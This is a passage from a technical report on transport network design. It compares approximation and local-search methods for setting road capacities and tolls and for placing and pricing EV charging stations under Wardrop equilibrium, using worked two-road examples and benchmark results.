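$$k = \mu + \sqrt{\mu\,\frac{p}{1-p}}, \qquad \text{total cost} \le \left(\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{\mu(1-p)}\right)^2 C .$$

The bound is largest at $p = 1/(1+\mu)$, where it equals $1 + \mu$, the same factor as Marcotte's.

Gairing and colleagues describe this step as reducing capacities, but the formula often increases them. Their remark that halving all capacities gives a factor of 2 for any delays cannot be right either. On a single road with delay $u^4$ and a capacity price of 4, the relaxed cost is 5 per driver, and halving the capacity multiplies the delay by 16 and raises the cost to 18. The formula instead supports doubling capacities, since with $\mu \le 1$ and $k = 2$, travel time and construction cost each at most double.

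### The better of the two methods

Marcotte's method works well when construction is a small part of the relaxed cost, because the amount it adds to that cost is a fraction of the construction cost. For affine delays, its factor is $1 + \tfrac12(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the relaxed cost that isn't construction. Uniform scaling does better when construction is a large part. With affine delays, construction is at most half of the relaxed cost because it equals the cost of congestion, so $p$ lies between 0.5 and 1.

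| Travel time as a share of the relaxed cost | Factor of Marcotte's method | Factor of uniform scaling | Scaling factor $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.61 | 1.195 | 1.195 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.025 | 1.180 | 2.43 |

The two factors are equal at $p = 25/41$, where both are $49/41 \approx 1.195$. Solving the relaxed problem gives $p$, so the planner needs to run only uniform scaling if $p$ is at most $25/41$, and only Marcotte's method otherwise.

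The same argument works for other delay functions, with these worst-case factors:

| Delay functions | Relaxed capacities unchanged | Either method alone | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 1.333 | 1.25 | 1.195 |
| Quadratic | 1.63 | 1.385 | 1.300 |
| Cubic | 1.90 | 1.472 | 1.369 |
| Fourth power (Bureau of Public Roads) | 2.15 | 1.535 | 1.418 |
| Any convex | no limit | 2 | 1.8 |

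A planner can usually get a better guarantee for a particular network than the table gives. Suppose delays follow the Bureau of Public Roads formula and capacity is priced so that the relaxed plan puts traffic at practical capacity on every road. Relative to the travel time on an empty road, travel then costs 1.15 and construction adds 0.6, so $p \approx 0.66$. Marcotte's method cuts each capacity by about a third, and its factor is 1.23, well below 1.418. The planner can also get a guarantee for the finished plan, at no extra effort, by dividing its cost by the relaxed cost.

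With uniform scaling, the planner may find a better plan by also trying values of $k$ other than the one from the formula. Each further value takes only one equilibrium calculation, and the planner can keep the best plan found without weakening the guarantee. In the village example, $k = 0.625$ gives the optimal plan, and in the two-road example $k = 1$ does.

The factor of 49/41, first published in 2014, still appears to be the best known for affine delays. The hardness proof rules out only factors below about 1.00002, so a much better method may exist. Gairing and colleagues list approximation as an open question for delays that depend on traffic on other roads and for traffic that varies over the day.

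### A fixed budget

Many planners cannot trade travel time against money. They have a budget and aim to minimize total travel time within it. Lowering capacities to save money then makes no sense, since unspent money is worth nothing.

In the village example with a budget of one hour, building the capacity from the relaxed problem gives a total travel time of 3.2 hours, the lowest possible within the budget. Marcotte's method would halve that capacity and raise the total to 3.6 hours. When capacity had a price, the half unit saved made up for the slower trips.

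The remaining simple method is to solve the relaxed problem, build the result and accept the equilibrium that follows. *The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing*, by Bhaskar, Ligett and Schulman, shows that the relaxed problem is convex for polynomial delays, even on a network that already has roads. The price of anarchy then guarantees a result within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum for affine delays, and within a factor that grows roughly as $p/\log p$ for polynomials of degree $p$.

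They also prove that no fast algorithm can beat 4/3, even for a single origin-destination pair, unless P = NP. The proof hides Braess's paradox inside a harder question. One unit of traffic travels from a start to an end, and in between lies a network of unbuilt roads with four marked junctions:

- The road from the start to $s_1$ and the road from $t_2$ to the end each take one hour once the planner has widened them.
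- The road from the start to $s_2$ and the road from $t_1$ to the end each take $x$ hours with traffic $x$, and no amount of money improves them.

If the planner can build one path from $s_1$ to $t_1$ and another from $s_2$ to $t_2$ that share no junction, half the drivers take each route and the trip takes 1.5 hours. If any two such paths must meet, building both also opens a way from $s_2$ to $t_1$ over both congestible roads, which is the harmful link in Braess's network. The trip then takes at least two hours whatever the planner builds, 4/3 as long as in the first case. Deciding whether two separate paths exist is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 4/3 unless P = NP. This holds even when the planner has unlimited money, because the difficulty is in choosing which roads to build.

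Simple networks allow better results. On parallel roads with affine delays, all of them in use, the best plan spends the whole budget on a single road. If road $e$ takes $a_e + x_e/c_e$ hours and total traffic is $d$, every trip takes

$$L = \frac{d + \sum_e c_e a_e}{\sum_e c_e} .$$

Spending raises each $c_e$ in proportion to the money. Along any line between two ways of dividing the budget, a ratio of this kind always rises, always falls or stays constant, so at least one best plan spends the whole budget on a single road. In the two-road example with two units of traffic, each trip takes 1.5 hours. If the budget buys one unit of capacity, a trip takes 1 hour when the planner spends it all on road 1, 1.33 hours when the planner spends it all on road 2, and 1.17 hours when the planner splits it evenly.

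For series-parallel networks with polynomial delays, Bhaskar and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the planner likes, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the required precision. It rounds traffic and spending to a grid and searches for the best rounded plan. The rounded traffic is generally not an equilibrium, but on these networks the resulting equilibrium is no slower. This does not hold on networks with Braess's paradox, where the equilibrium can be much slower than the planned traffic.

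### Why existing roads weaken the guarantees

The factors of 5/4 and 49/41 hold only when every road starts with zero capacity. If a road already has capacity $c$, the planner needs to add only $v\sqrt{b/l} - c$, or nothing when traffic is light. The cost per driver then changes with traffic, so shortest-path searches no longer solve the relaxed problem, although it remains convex.

Convexity does not keep drivers on the routes in the relaxed plan, because roads that the plan does not use stay open. Lowering capacities may now mean removing lanes, which costs money instead of saving it. Even having a single origin and destination no longer guarantees an exact solution.

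Suppose road 1 of the two-road example already exists, takes $x_1$ hours and cannot be widened, while capacity on road 2 costs almost nothing. The relaxed plan greatly widens road 2 and sends half the traffic there, for a total travel time of 0.75. In equilibrium, however, all drivers stay on road 1, where the trip takes an hour, and road 2 is empty. No plan achieves a total below 1, so the relaxed bound is a quarter too low.

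The simple method keeps its guarantee here, since the price-of-anarchy bound applies to any network. If the planner builds the relaxed capacities, the building cost is unchanged and, with affine delays, travel time is at most 4/3 of its relaxed value. The total cost is therefore at most $1 + p/3$ times the relaxed cost, where $p$ is travel time's share of the relaxed cost. This bound is close to 4/3 for a city that adds a little capacity to a large existing network, because nearly all the cost is travel time.

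### Guarantees for restricted tolls

When only some roads can be tolled, charging nothing is a 4/3-approximation with affine delays. Exact algorithms improve on this only for very simple networks. Jelinek and colleagues remark that the restriction to parallel roads in most of this work is basically unavoidable unless one accepts an approximation.

Bonifaci and colleagues give such an approximation for capped tolls on networks with any number of origin-destination pairs and polynomial delays. In their proof, they construct the tolls and bound the resulting travel time relative to the system optimum. The improvement over the untolled price of anarchy can be large if the caps are not too tight on the roads with the steepest delays. In the two-road example, a toll capped at 0.4 hours on road 1 can reduce total travel time to 0.88, which is 0.6 per cent above the system optimum, compared with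 14 per cent without tolls.

A bound relative to the system optimum can make a good plan look poor, because the permitted tolls may not be able to achieve that optimum. If one road always takes an hour, the other takes $x$ hours, and the planner may toll only the first, the total travel time is 1 whatever the toll, while the system optimum is 0.75. No plan does better than charging nothing, although that plan's ratio to the system optimum is 4/3.

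*The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing* cites a proof that, if the planner counts tolls as a cost to drivers and delays are linear, it is NP-hard to guarantee an approximation factor better than 4/3, which charging no tolls already achieves.

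## Local search on large networks

Exact methods run out of time well before a network reaches the size of a city, as Anjos and Neto found with revenue tolls on Eastern Massachusetts. For larger networks, planners usually turn to local search, which starts from some plan, finds a small change that improves it, and repeats until no small change helps. The result is often good, but the method can't rule out that a very different plan is better.

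### Alternating between planner and drivers

In the simplest method, in use since the 1970s, the planner treats traffic as fixed and chooses the best plan without predicting how drivers will respond. The traffic then settles into a new equilibrium, and the two steps repeat until nothing changes. Both steps are easy. In the first, the best capacity for each road depends on that road alone because traffic is fixed.

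Suppose two units of traffic use the roads in the two-road example, and the planner can add capacity $y$ to road 1, which lowers its delay to $x_1/(1+y)$. The planner minimises total travel time plus $y$ hours for the added capacity. For $y$ up to 1, the total travel time at equilibrium is $6/(2+y)$, so the best choice is $y = 0.449$, which gives a sum of 2.899 hours. A planner who holds $x_1$ fixed minimises $x_1^2/(1+y) + y$ instead, which gives $y = x_1 - 1$.

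| Round | Traffic on road 1 | Capacity the planner chooses | Combined cost after traffic settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.943 |
| 3 | 1.929 | 0.929 | 2.977 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first round comes very close to the best plan by luck. Each later round makes things worse, because the planner widens the road again for drivers whom the last widening attracted. In the end, the combined cost is the same as if the planner had built nothing.

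At that end point, the planner cannot improve the plan for the current traffic, and no driver can find a quicker route on the current roads. This is the equilibrium of a Cournot game, in which the planner and drivers move simultaneously, so the planner gives up the advantage of moving first.

The method breaks down with tolls. Total travel time does not depend on the tolls once the traffic is fixed, so every toll looks equally good, which Li and colleagues call an idle problem. Revenue does depend on the toll, but with everyone on road 1 it equals the toll and appears to grow without limit. If the law caps the toll at two hours, the planner charges two hours, everyone moves to road 2 and revenue is zero. With a cap of 1.5 hours, the method settles at the cap, where revenue is 0.375, although a toll of one hour would raise 0.5.

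### The slope at an equilibrium

A planner who wants to keep the first-mover advantage needs to know how the traffic will respond to a small change in the plan. If $\Phi(z)$ is the objective at the equilibrium for plan $z$, its slope is

$$\nabla \Phi(z) = \nabla_z F + \left(\frac{dx}{dz}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x F ,$$

and the planner repeatedly takes a step

$$z \leftarrow \Pi_Z\big(z - \rho\, \nabla \Phi(z)\big),$$

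where $\rho$ is the step size and $\Pi_Z$ moves the result to the nearest permitted plan. The difficult part is $dx/dz$, the response of the equilibrium traffic.

Sensitivity analysis obtains this response by assuming that a very small change in the plan leaves the same routes in use. The costs of those routes must then change by equal amounts, and total traffic must stay the same. In the two-road example, let $x_1'$, $x_2'$ and $\lambda'$ be the changes in traffic and trip cost per extra hour of toll on road 1. They satisfy

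$$x_1' + 1 = \lambda', \qquad x_2' = \lambda', \qquad x_1' + x_2' = 0 ,$$

so $x_1' = -\tfrac12$ and $x_2' = \tfrac12$. At a toll of 0.2 hours, with traffic of 0.9 and 0.1, total travel time changes at a rate of $2x_1x_1' + (1 + 2x_2)x_2' = -0.3$, so the toll should rise. A step size of 0.5 takes it to 0.35, then to 0.425, and each further step halves the remaining distance to the best toll, 0.5.

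This calculation requires every cheapest route to carry some traffic at equilibrium. The condition fails at a toll of zero, where road 2 is empty but costs the same as road 1. A small toll moves some drivers to road 2 but a small subsidy moves nobody, so total travel time has a different slope on each side of zero.

On a city network, the linear system has one unknown for every route in use and another for every origin-destination pair. The Chicago Sketch network, a simplified model of the Chicago region, has 93,512 pairs, so the matrix has at least 187,000 rows and columns and would take about 280 gigabytes to store in full. The work of solving the system grows with the cube of its size. The planner must also choose a set of independent routes, since route flows are not unique, and rounding errors can make that choice unreliable.

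Proofs that such a search converges usually require the objective to be differentiable everywhere. *On Finding the Leader's Strategy in Quadratic Aggregative Stackelberg Pricing Games* (Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis, 2023) proves convergence for charging prices, using a rule that shortens each step until it reduces the leader's objective by enough. Its followers are a few taxi companies with quadratic costs, whereas with Wardrop drivers the objective's slope can jump whenever a route comes into or goes out of use.

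### Differentiating the drivers' adjustment

Li and colleagues avoid the linear system by simulating drivers who adjust their routes from day to day. If $p_k$ is the share of a pair's drivers on route $k$ and $c_k$ is the cost of that route, the next day's shares are

$$p_k \leftarrow \frac{p_k\, e^{-r c_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-r c_j}} ,$$

where $r$ sets the speed of adjustment and the sum runs over the pair's routes. The rule has the name imitative logit dynamics, because drivers move to cheaper routes that others already use. With a half-hour toll on road 1, an even split at the start and $r = 1$, the share on road 1 goes from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73, and approaches the equilibrium value of 0.75.

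Each day's shares are a smooth function of the previous day's shares and the tolls, so the chain rule gives the slope of the final result. The software that trains neural networks does this automatically. It runs the adjustment forwards, storing the traffic and costs of every day, then works backwards through them. The Frank-Wolfe method would not work here because its shortest paths change abruptly. Time and memory grow in proportion to the number of days times the number of routes, and the backward pass takes at most about a third more arithmetic than the forward pass. Li and colleagues report that a few hundred days usually bring the traffic close enough to equilibrium.

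They prove that the adjustment converges to a Wardrop equilibrium under three conditions:

- The route costs must satisfy a regularity condition, which holds if each road's delay is a smooth, nondecreasing function of its own traffic.
- The adjustment speed $r$ must be small enough.
- The starting traffic must include every route that some equilibrium needs, since drivers never imitate a route that nobody uses.

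A planner cannot know those routes in advance, so the program adds the cheapest route for each origin-destination pair after every change of plan. The theorem does not cover the plan itself, and Li and colleagues describe the method as a local search that can get trapped in a local optimum.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Simulating the adjustment all the way to equilibrium for every plan is slow on a congested network, so Li and colleagues also propose a faster method. The planner simulates only a few days from the current traffic, differentiates through those days and uses the result to update the plan. While the planner updates the plan, the traffic moves forward by the same number of days.

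This approach lies between alternating optimisation, in which the planner looks no days ahead, and full anticipation. Suppose the planner in the two-road example wants to maximise revenue, with a toll cap of two hours and $r = 1$.

| Days the planner looks ahead | Toll at which planner and drivers settle | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.489 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.4999 |
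| Until equilibrium | 1 | 0.5 |

Li and colleagues have no proof that the shortcut converges, and call it a heuristic.

### Tests on road capacity

They tested these methods on continuous network design, with Bureau of Public Roads delay functions and a building cost that grows with the square of the added capacity. On Braess's network, where the exact optimum is known, alternating optimisation added more capacity to the harmful link than to any other road, and its plan cost 34 per cent more than the optimum. The shortcut, looking only one day ahead, came within 0.02 per cent of the optimum and added no capacity to that link.

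On larger networks nobody knows the optimum. The percentages below show how far each plan's total cost lies above the lower bound from the high-point relaxation, so the optimal plan's percentage may be anywhere between zero and the lowest figure in each column. The planner could widen 10 roads in Sioux Falls and 50 in each of the other networks.

| Method | Sioux Falls (528 pairs) | Barcelona (7,865 pairs) | Chicago Sketch (93,512 pairs) |
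|---|---|---|---|
| No new capacity | 28.63% | 4.33% | 6.92% |
| Simulated annealing | 2.83%, 24 min | 3.00%, 514 min | 3.48%, 2,244 min |
| Sensitivity analysis | 2.83%, 117 s | diverged | not enough memory |
| Adjustment run to equilibrium | 2.83%, 19 s | 2.62%, 7.3 min | 3.39%, 81 min |
| Shortcut, 40 days ahead | 2.97%, 2.3 s | 2.65%, 2.2 min | 3.40%, 17 min |
| Shortcut, 10 days ahead | 3.23%, 1.3 s | 2.67%, 1.4 min | 3.40%, 4.4 min |
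| The relaxation's own plan | 3.23%, 0.8 s | 2.72%, 1.8 min | 3.41%, 9.3 min |
| Alternating optimisation | 3.50%, 0.7 s | 2.99%, 13 s | 3.43%, 1.5 min |

Sensitivity analysis matched the best plan in Sioux Falls but failed on both larger networks. In Barcelona, the choice of independent routes went wrong, and the search diverged after five rounds. A variant that avoids this choice diverged after 50 rounds, which took about 100 minutes.

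The fast methods did surprisingly well on Chicago Sketch. Alternating optimisation took 1.5 minutes, and its plan cost only 0.04 percentage points more than one that took 81 minutes to find. Patrice Marcotte's 1986 work suggests a reason. For networks built from scratch, he related the worst case of alternating optimisation to the price of anarchy, which is usually small in real cities. But small examples like Braess's network show that a planner should compare the method's plan with others before relying on it.

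### Comparing equilibria at nearby plans

Masiha and colleagues do without derivatives. Their method treats the equilibrium calculation as a black box and estimates the slope from two nearby plans. With $k$ tolls or capacities to set, it picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, computes the equilibria at $z + \rho u$ and $z - \rho u$, and forms

$$g = \frac{k}{2\rho}\,\big(\Phi(z + \rho u) - \Phi(z - \rho u)\big)\, u ,$$

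where $\rho$ is now the distance to the test plans. The factor $k$ compensates for the fact that a random direction captures only a small part of the slope when there are many decisions. The method averages $g$ over several directions and then takes a step as before.

In the two-road example at a toll of 0.2 hours, test tolls of 0.15 and 0.25 give total travel times of 0.93625 and 0.90625. Their difference divided by 0.1 is $-0.3$, the same slope that sensitivity analysis gave. An error of 0.003 in either total would change the estimate by 0.03, a tenth of its value, so the equilibria have to be computed accurately.

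The method stores only the current plan and traffic, and it computes equilibria with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, using ordinary shortest-path searches. The method's convergence theorem also covers objectives with kinks. The theorem assumes that delays strictly increase with traffic, that the potential rises at least quadratically around its minimum, and that neither the delays nor the planner's objective changes too abruptly. The second assumption holds if the slope of every delay function stays above some positive minimum, as it does for affine delays. The Bureau of Public Roads function does not meet this sufficient condition because its slope is zero on an empty road.

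Under these assumptions, if the equilibria are accurate enough, the average result is an approximate Goldstein stationary point, meaning that some weighted average of the slopes at plans within distance $\rho$ is close to zero, after allowing for any limits on the plan. In the worst case, the number of shortest-path searches needed for this guarantee grows 64-fold when the planner halves the permitted slope and eightfold when the planner halves $\rho$.

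The experiments used small parts of real networks, with the leader dividing a fixed amount of capacity among the roads. The baseline was a 2021 method by Shinsaku Sakaue and Kengo Nakamura that differentiates through a smoothed equilibrium calculation. On a part of Winnipeg with 49 junctions and 82 roads, the new method was about 23 times faster per round, used 0.28 gigabytes of memory instead of 10.2, and reached a comparable total cost. In a harder test on a part of Philadelphia, drivers chose among about 380 trillion round tours through fixed stops. In that test, the baseline needed 194 gigabytes and completed five rounds in ten hours.

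To save time, some versions searched only a random sample of tours for the lowest-cost one. Samples that favoured short tours worked well in Philadelphia. On a Chicago test with routes through every junction, the sampled versions reached a low total cost but were about a hundred times further from equilibrium than the exact search, so their low totals are not evidence of good plans.

These tests do not show that the method suits a whole city. The Winnipeg problem had only one origin and one destination, yet each round took 24,000 shortest-path searches because it computed eight equilibria with 3,000 steps each. Masiha and colleagues did not compare their method with the one by Li and colleagues, whose largest network has 93,512 origin-destination pairs.

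### Rules of thumb for tolls

Simpler methods for tolling some of the roads use the system optimum as a guide. Harks and colleagues proposed three, each of which needs only one ordinary equilibrium calculation per round:

- The marginal-cost rule starts with marginal-cost tolls on the permitted roads. It then raises the toll on any road that has more traffic than at the system optimum and lowers the others.
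- The exponential rule multiplies each toll by a factor above 1 if the road's marginal cost is higher than at the system optimum, and by a factor below 1 if it is lower.
- The step-by-step rule starts with no tolls. It repeatedly adds a small amount on the permitted road with the highest marginal cost, and drops a road from the list once its traffic is no higher than at the system optimum.

If only road 1 of the two-road example may have a toll, the marginal-cost rule starts with a toll of 0.75 hours. This leaves 0.625 units of traffic on the road, less than the 0.75 units at the system optimum, so the toll then falls towards 0.5 hours. The step-by-step rule reaches 0.5 hours from below.

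Li and colleagues compared these rules with their own methods, using a slightly revised marginal-cost rule. The table shows the percentage of excess delay that remained, from 100 per cent at the untolled equilibrium to zero at the system optimum.

| Method | Sioux Falls (18 toll roads) | Barcelona (20 toll roads) | Chicago Sketch (40 toll roads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 16.5% | 82.8% | 101.8% |
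| Exponential rule | 62.8% | 88.4% | 156.8% |
| Step-by-step rule | 20.9% | 83.6% | 97.1% |
| Marginal-cost rule | 21.3% | 78.7% | 93.3% |
| Shortcut, starting without tolls | 23.7% | 76.0% | 92.3% |
| Adjustment run to equilibrium, starting without tolls | 21.3% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| The same, best of four starts | 16.5% | 73.7% | 91.8% |

The exponential rule made traffic in Chicago much worse than charging nothing, probably because tolls push drivers onto roads that the planner is not allowed to toll, and the rule ignores the delay there. Even the best tolls for Chicago removed only about 8 per cent of the excess delay, so choosing better roads to toll might well help more than fine-tuning the tolls on these 40 roads.

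Simulated annealing tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan, though less often over time, so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor one. On the Chicago network it ran for 27 hours and computed 10,000 equilibria without finding a plan better than charging no tolls. The full adjustment method took 23 minutes. Li and colleagues suspect that many tolling plans are almost equally good when the price of anarchy is small, which leaves little to guide a random search. Genetic algorithms have the same weakness. Their main advantage is that they can handle yes-or-no decisions, which have no slope to follow.

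### What a stationary point is worth

A stationary point is a plan that no small change improves to first order, either because the slope is zero there or because improving further would break a limit such as a toll cap. It need not be the best plan, even among nearby ones, and checking whether it is locally optimal is NP-hard for bilevel problems in general.

Suppose a search in the two-road example starts with a toll of 2.5 hours on road 1. Nobody uses the road, revenue is zero and total travel time is 2, the worst result any toll can produce. Slightly raising or lowering the toll changes nothing, so the slope is zero and every method above stops:

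- Sensitivity analysis leaves road 1 out of the equations because it is not in use.
- In the adjustment process, the share of drivers on road 1 falls by at least 39 per cent a day when few are left on it and $r = 1$. After 100 days the slope of revenue is below $10^{-18}$.
- The derivative-free method finds the same equilibrium at 2.45 and 2.55 hours.

Testing nearby plans helps only close to the edge of the flat region. At a toll of 2.04 hours, for example, the search tests 1.99, which earns 0.01, and 2.09, which earns nothing, so it lowers the toll.

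Kinks weaken the guarantee further. In the earlier example with three parallel roads, total travel time rises until the toll on road 3 reaches 0.134 hours and then falls. The slopes on the two sides are about 0.13 and $-0.15$, so some weighted average of them is zero. This toll is therefore a Goldstein stationary point, although it is locally the worst. A search would rarely stop exactly there, but the theorem does not rule it out.

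Planners can often keep the search from stopping at a poor plan by choosing the starting plan carefully. A toll cap derived from the toll-free routes, two hours in the two-road example, keeps the search out of the flat region. Starting with low tolls also helps, because most roads then still have traffic and the search can use the slope to improve the tolls.

Starting a local search from several plans is the most useful precaution against a poor result. Li and colleagues tested a small network in which the planner could toll three roads. From zero tolls, all their local methods stopped with 97.6 per cent of the excess delay remaining, although the best tolls leave 73.1 per cent. When they started from the plan given by any of the three rules of thumb, sensitivity analysis and the full adjustment method both reached the best tolls. But when the planner could toll only two of those roads, the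 rules gave plans worse than no tolls, and some searches that started from them stopped at 103 per cent. The planner should therefore include zero tolls among the starting plans and keep the best result.

A relaxation can bound how much better another plan could be, which running the search from more starting points cannot do. With the toll of 2.5 hours, total travel time is 2, while the system optimum is 0.875, a gap large enough to suggest that a better toll might exist. For the 18 toll roads in Sioux Falls, Lawphongpanich and Hearn computed a tighter lower bound than the system optimum in 2004, using nonlinear cuts derived from the variational inequality. That bound is 72.10, and the best tolls known when Li and colleagues wrote give a total travel time of 72.42. Other tolls on those roads can therefore reduce total travel time by at most about 0.4 per cent.

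## Choosing charging sites and prices together

Choosing charging sites before setting prices can rule out the best plan. Suppose every driver in the two-road example has to charge on the way. Site 1, on road 1, is already open. Opening site 2, on road 2, costs $K$, converted into hours.

| Plan | Total travel time | Travel time plus building cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 only, at any price | 1 | 1 |
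| Both sites, equal prices | 1 | $1 + K$ |
| Both sites, site 1 dearer by half an hour | 0.875 | $0.875 + K$ |

At equal prices nobody uses site 2, so a planner who chooses sites first never builds it, because it would only add cost. With only site 1 open, changing its price does not help either, because drivers have nowhere else to go. A planner who alternates between the two decisions therefore keeps only site 1, although making both changes together is worthwhile whenever $K$ is below 0.125.

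A planner who counts charging fees as a cost would not open site 2 even if opening it were free, because any price that sends drivers there raises everyone's cost above one hour.

Few models cover both siting and pricing. Nankali and Levin's exact siting method takes a single price as given. *Integrated Location, Sizing, and Pricing for EV Charging Stations* (Anjos, Bouras and colleagues, 2024) combines the two decisions, as does Pizzuti's *Bilevel design and pricing of EV charging stations with deviation-flow*, in which a planner picks sites, station designs and prices for each period of the day to maximise revenue. Drivers in Pizzuti's model minimise their charging costs, given prices and the availability of chargers, and Pizzuti tests the model on randomly generated problems. The model by Aminikalibar and colleagues, which has Wardrop drivers on congested roads, is the closest to the subject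 of this report.

### Routes, queues and fees in one model

In that model, let $m_e$ be the length of road $e$, $u_e$ its capacity, $\mu$ the number of cars a charger can serve in an hour, and $V$ the value of an hour in pounds. If $v_i$ drivers charge at location $i$, which has $n_i$ chargers and the price $p_i$, a driver who takes route $r$ and charges there bears the cost

$$V\left(\sum_{e \in r} \frac{m_e x_e}{u_e} + \frac{v_i}{\mu n_i}\right) + p_i .$$

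The cost for drivers who do not charge includes only the road terms. The planner sets the $n_i$ and $p_i$ to minimise the total of these costs, with at most $B$ chargers overall and a profit of at least 20 per cent at each location.

Every delay in this formula is proportional to traffic, so an empty road takes no time to drive. This removes the effect that made joint planning worthwhile in the two-road example. If a road takes $b x$ hours, its term in the Beckmann potential is $\tfrac12 b x^2$, which is half the total time that drivers spend on it. The same holds for the queues, so the traffic pattern that minimises the potential also minimises total time. For any given set of chargers, equal prices therefore produce the system optimum, and price differences cannot reduce total time. In the two-road example, if road 2 took $x_2$ hours instead of $1 + x_2$, drivers would split evenly without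 any price difference.

Setting different prices at different sites is still useful in this model, because rents differ and the objective includes fees. Suppose a charger costs £20 in rent and upkeep over the peak in a suburb and £60 in the centre, electricity costs £7.50 per car, and there are four chargers for every ten drivers. The profit floor then requires a price of £18.60 in the suburb and £37.80 in the centre. A single price for both sites would make suburban drivers pay £19.20 more than necessary.

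### Two shortcuts

The full problem has a traffic variable for every combination of route and charging place, and the number of chargers must be a whole number. Aminikalibar and colleagues make the problem smaller in two ways.

They first compute an equilibrium for the drivers who do not charge, ignoring those who do. They then hold that traffic fixed while they optimise chargers, prices and the routes of charging drivers, on the grounds that few drivers charge on the way. But prices at charging sites steer only the drivers who charge, and other drivers may fill the road space they leave.

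Suppose two units of traffic use the two roads and 13 per cent of them, 0.26 units, need to charge. The other 1.74 units put 1.37 on road 1 and 0.37 on road 2. A planner who treats that traffic as fixed predicts a gain from pricing site 1 at least 0.26 hours above site 2, which sends all the charging drivers to road 2 and cuts the predicted total time from 3 to 2.904. But road 1 would then take 1.37 hours and road 2 would take 1.63, so other drivers would switch to road 1 until both roads took 1.5 hours again. The total time would return to 3.

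A companion study, *Strategic Infrastructure Design via Multi-Agent Congestion Games with Joint Placement and Pricing* (Aminikalibar, Farhadi and Chli, 2026), checked this shortcut on the Nguyen-Dupuis network, a test network with 13 junctions and 19 roads. With 13 per cent of drivers charging, the flows of non-charging drivers differed by less than 1 per cent from those in the joint model. However, the two-road example shows that the share of charging drivers alone does not determine whether the shortcut is accurate.

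For higher shares, the method alternates between optimising the charging side with other traffic fixed and recomputing the other traffic. Aminikalibar and colleagues leave the convergence of this version to future research. Even where it converges, the planner optimises in every round as if other traffic would not respond, a general weakness of alternating optimisation.

The other shortcut is to let the number of chargers at each location be fractional at first, then round every number down and give the leftover chargers to the locations with the largest fractions. For example, a fractional plan of 2.6, 1.7 and 0.7 chargers becomes 2, 2 and 1. The method then fixes these numbers and optimises prices and traffic again. Rounding works smoothly here partly because rent is charged per charger and opening a location costs nothing extra. The model has no counterpart to $K$, which makes siting a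 yes-or-no decision in the two-road example.

### Results on Sioux Falls

The main test used the Sioux Falls network, with three origin-destination pairs from residential areas to the centre. Each pair had 1,150 drivers, and 13 per cent of all drivers needed to charge. Each charger served four cars an hour, and sites fell into three rent zones.

Cost stopped falling at 169 chargers, because the rent for any more would have outweighed the benefit to drivers. With that many chargers, the joint plan reduced costs for drivers who charge by 16 per cent compared with optimising placement only, and by 19 per cent compared with optimising prices only. These percentages exclude the 87 per cent of drivers who do not charge.

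Both rival plans are simple. The placement-only plan sets one price everywhere, high enough to cover the most expensive location, so some of its extra cost is likely to be fees that drivers pay to the public authority, which owns the stations. The prices-only plan spreads chargers evenly, regardless of demand.

A planner who decides on sites and prices in turn would place the chargers under a uniform price and then adjust each price to local costs, which neither rival does. The planner could always keep the uniform price, so adjusting prices cannot make the result worse. Deciding in turn therefore loses at most about 16 per cent in this test, and possibly much less.

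The companion study reports gains of at least 10 per cent, rising to more than 40 per cent with a budget of 52 chargers. But only 60 drivers needed to charge in that test, and the joint plan gained nothing from chargers beyond the seventh. An even spread of 52 chargers puts four at every junction and provides nearly one for each charging driver, and the drivers pay the rent on them. The large gain therefore mostly reflects the waste of installing far more chargers than needed.

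Aminikalibar and colleagues also tested what happens when some stations lose power. Recomputing prices at the remaining stations lowered social cost by up to 32 per cent compared with leaving prices unchanged. This is a more practical argument for flexible prices than the comparison above, because a city cannot move its chargers quickly.

They solved the problems with IPOPT, a local solver, so a plan may be far from the best and comes with no bound on how far. Rounding raised social cost by less than 2 per cent on Sioux Falls and by at most 0.9 per cent in the companion study, compared with the solver's own fractional plan. These figures measure the loss from rounding, not the distance from the optimum. A fractional plan gives a lower bound on the cost of any whole-number plan only if it is the best fractional plan, and nobody has shown that the solver's plan is.

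For larger networks, the method starts with a limited set of candidate locations and repeatedly replaces those that receive no chargers until it has tried every candidate. With it, Aminikalibar and colleagues found feasible plans in reasonable time on artificial networks with up to 100 junctions. This too is a local search, because a location that is useless alongside one set of stations may be useful alongside another.

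### How long drivers would really wait

Another result is that each extra percentage point of charging drivers calls for about 13 more chargers. Thirteen points at 13 chargers each make 169, so the number of chargers is simply proportional to the number of charging drivers. The queue formula explains why. If $\rho = n_i / v_i$ is the number of chargers per driver at a location and $T_i$ the rent per charger, the wait and the lowest permitted price together cost each driver

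$$\frac{V}{\mu \rho} + 1.2\,(e_i + \rho\, T_i) ,$$

where $e_i$ is the cost of electricity per car. The best $\rho$ does not depend on how many drivers there are.

The waiting-time formula does not match how real queues behave. The 169 chargers can serve 676 cars an hour, so with about 450 drivers they are about two thirds busy, yet the formula gives an average wait of at least 40 minutes. In the standard queuing model, where arrivals and charging times are both random, an equally busy station with 20 chargers and 53 arrivals an hour has an average wait of about eight seconds. Spreading the 169 chargers over all 24 junctions would give about seven per station, and the average wait would still be only about a minute and a half.

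The formula also allows stations to be overloaded. The seven chargers in the companion study can serve 28 cars an hour. If its 60 charging drivers arrive within an hour, the formula gives a wait of just over two hours, but a real queue would keep growing for as long as the peak lasted. The charger numbers and prices in these plans both depend on the formula, so a planner should not use them without a better model of the queues.

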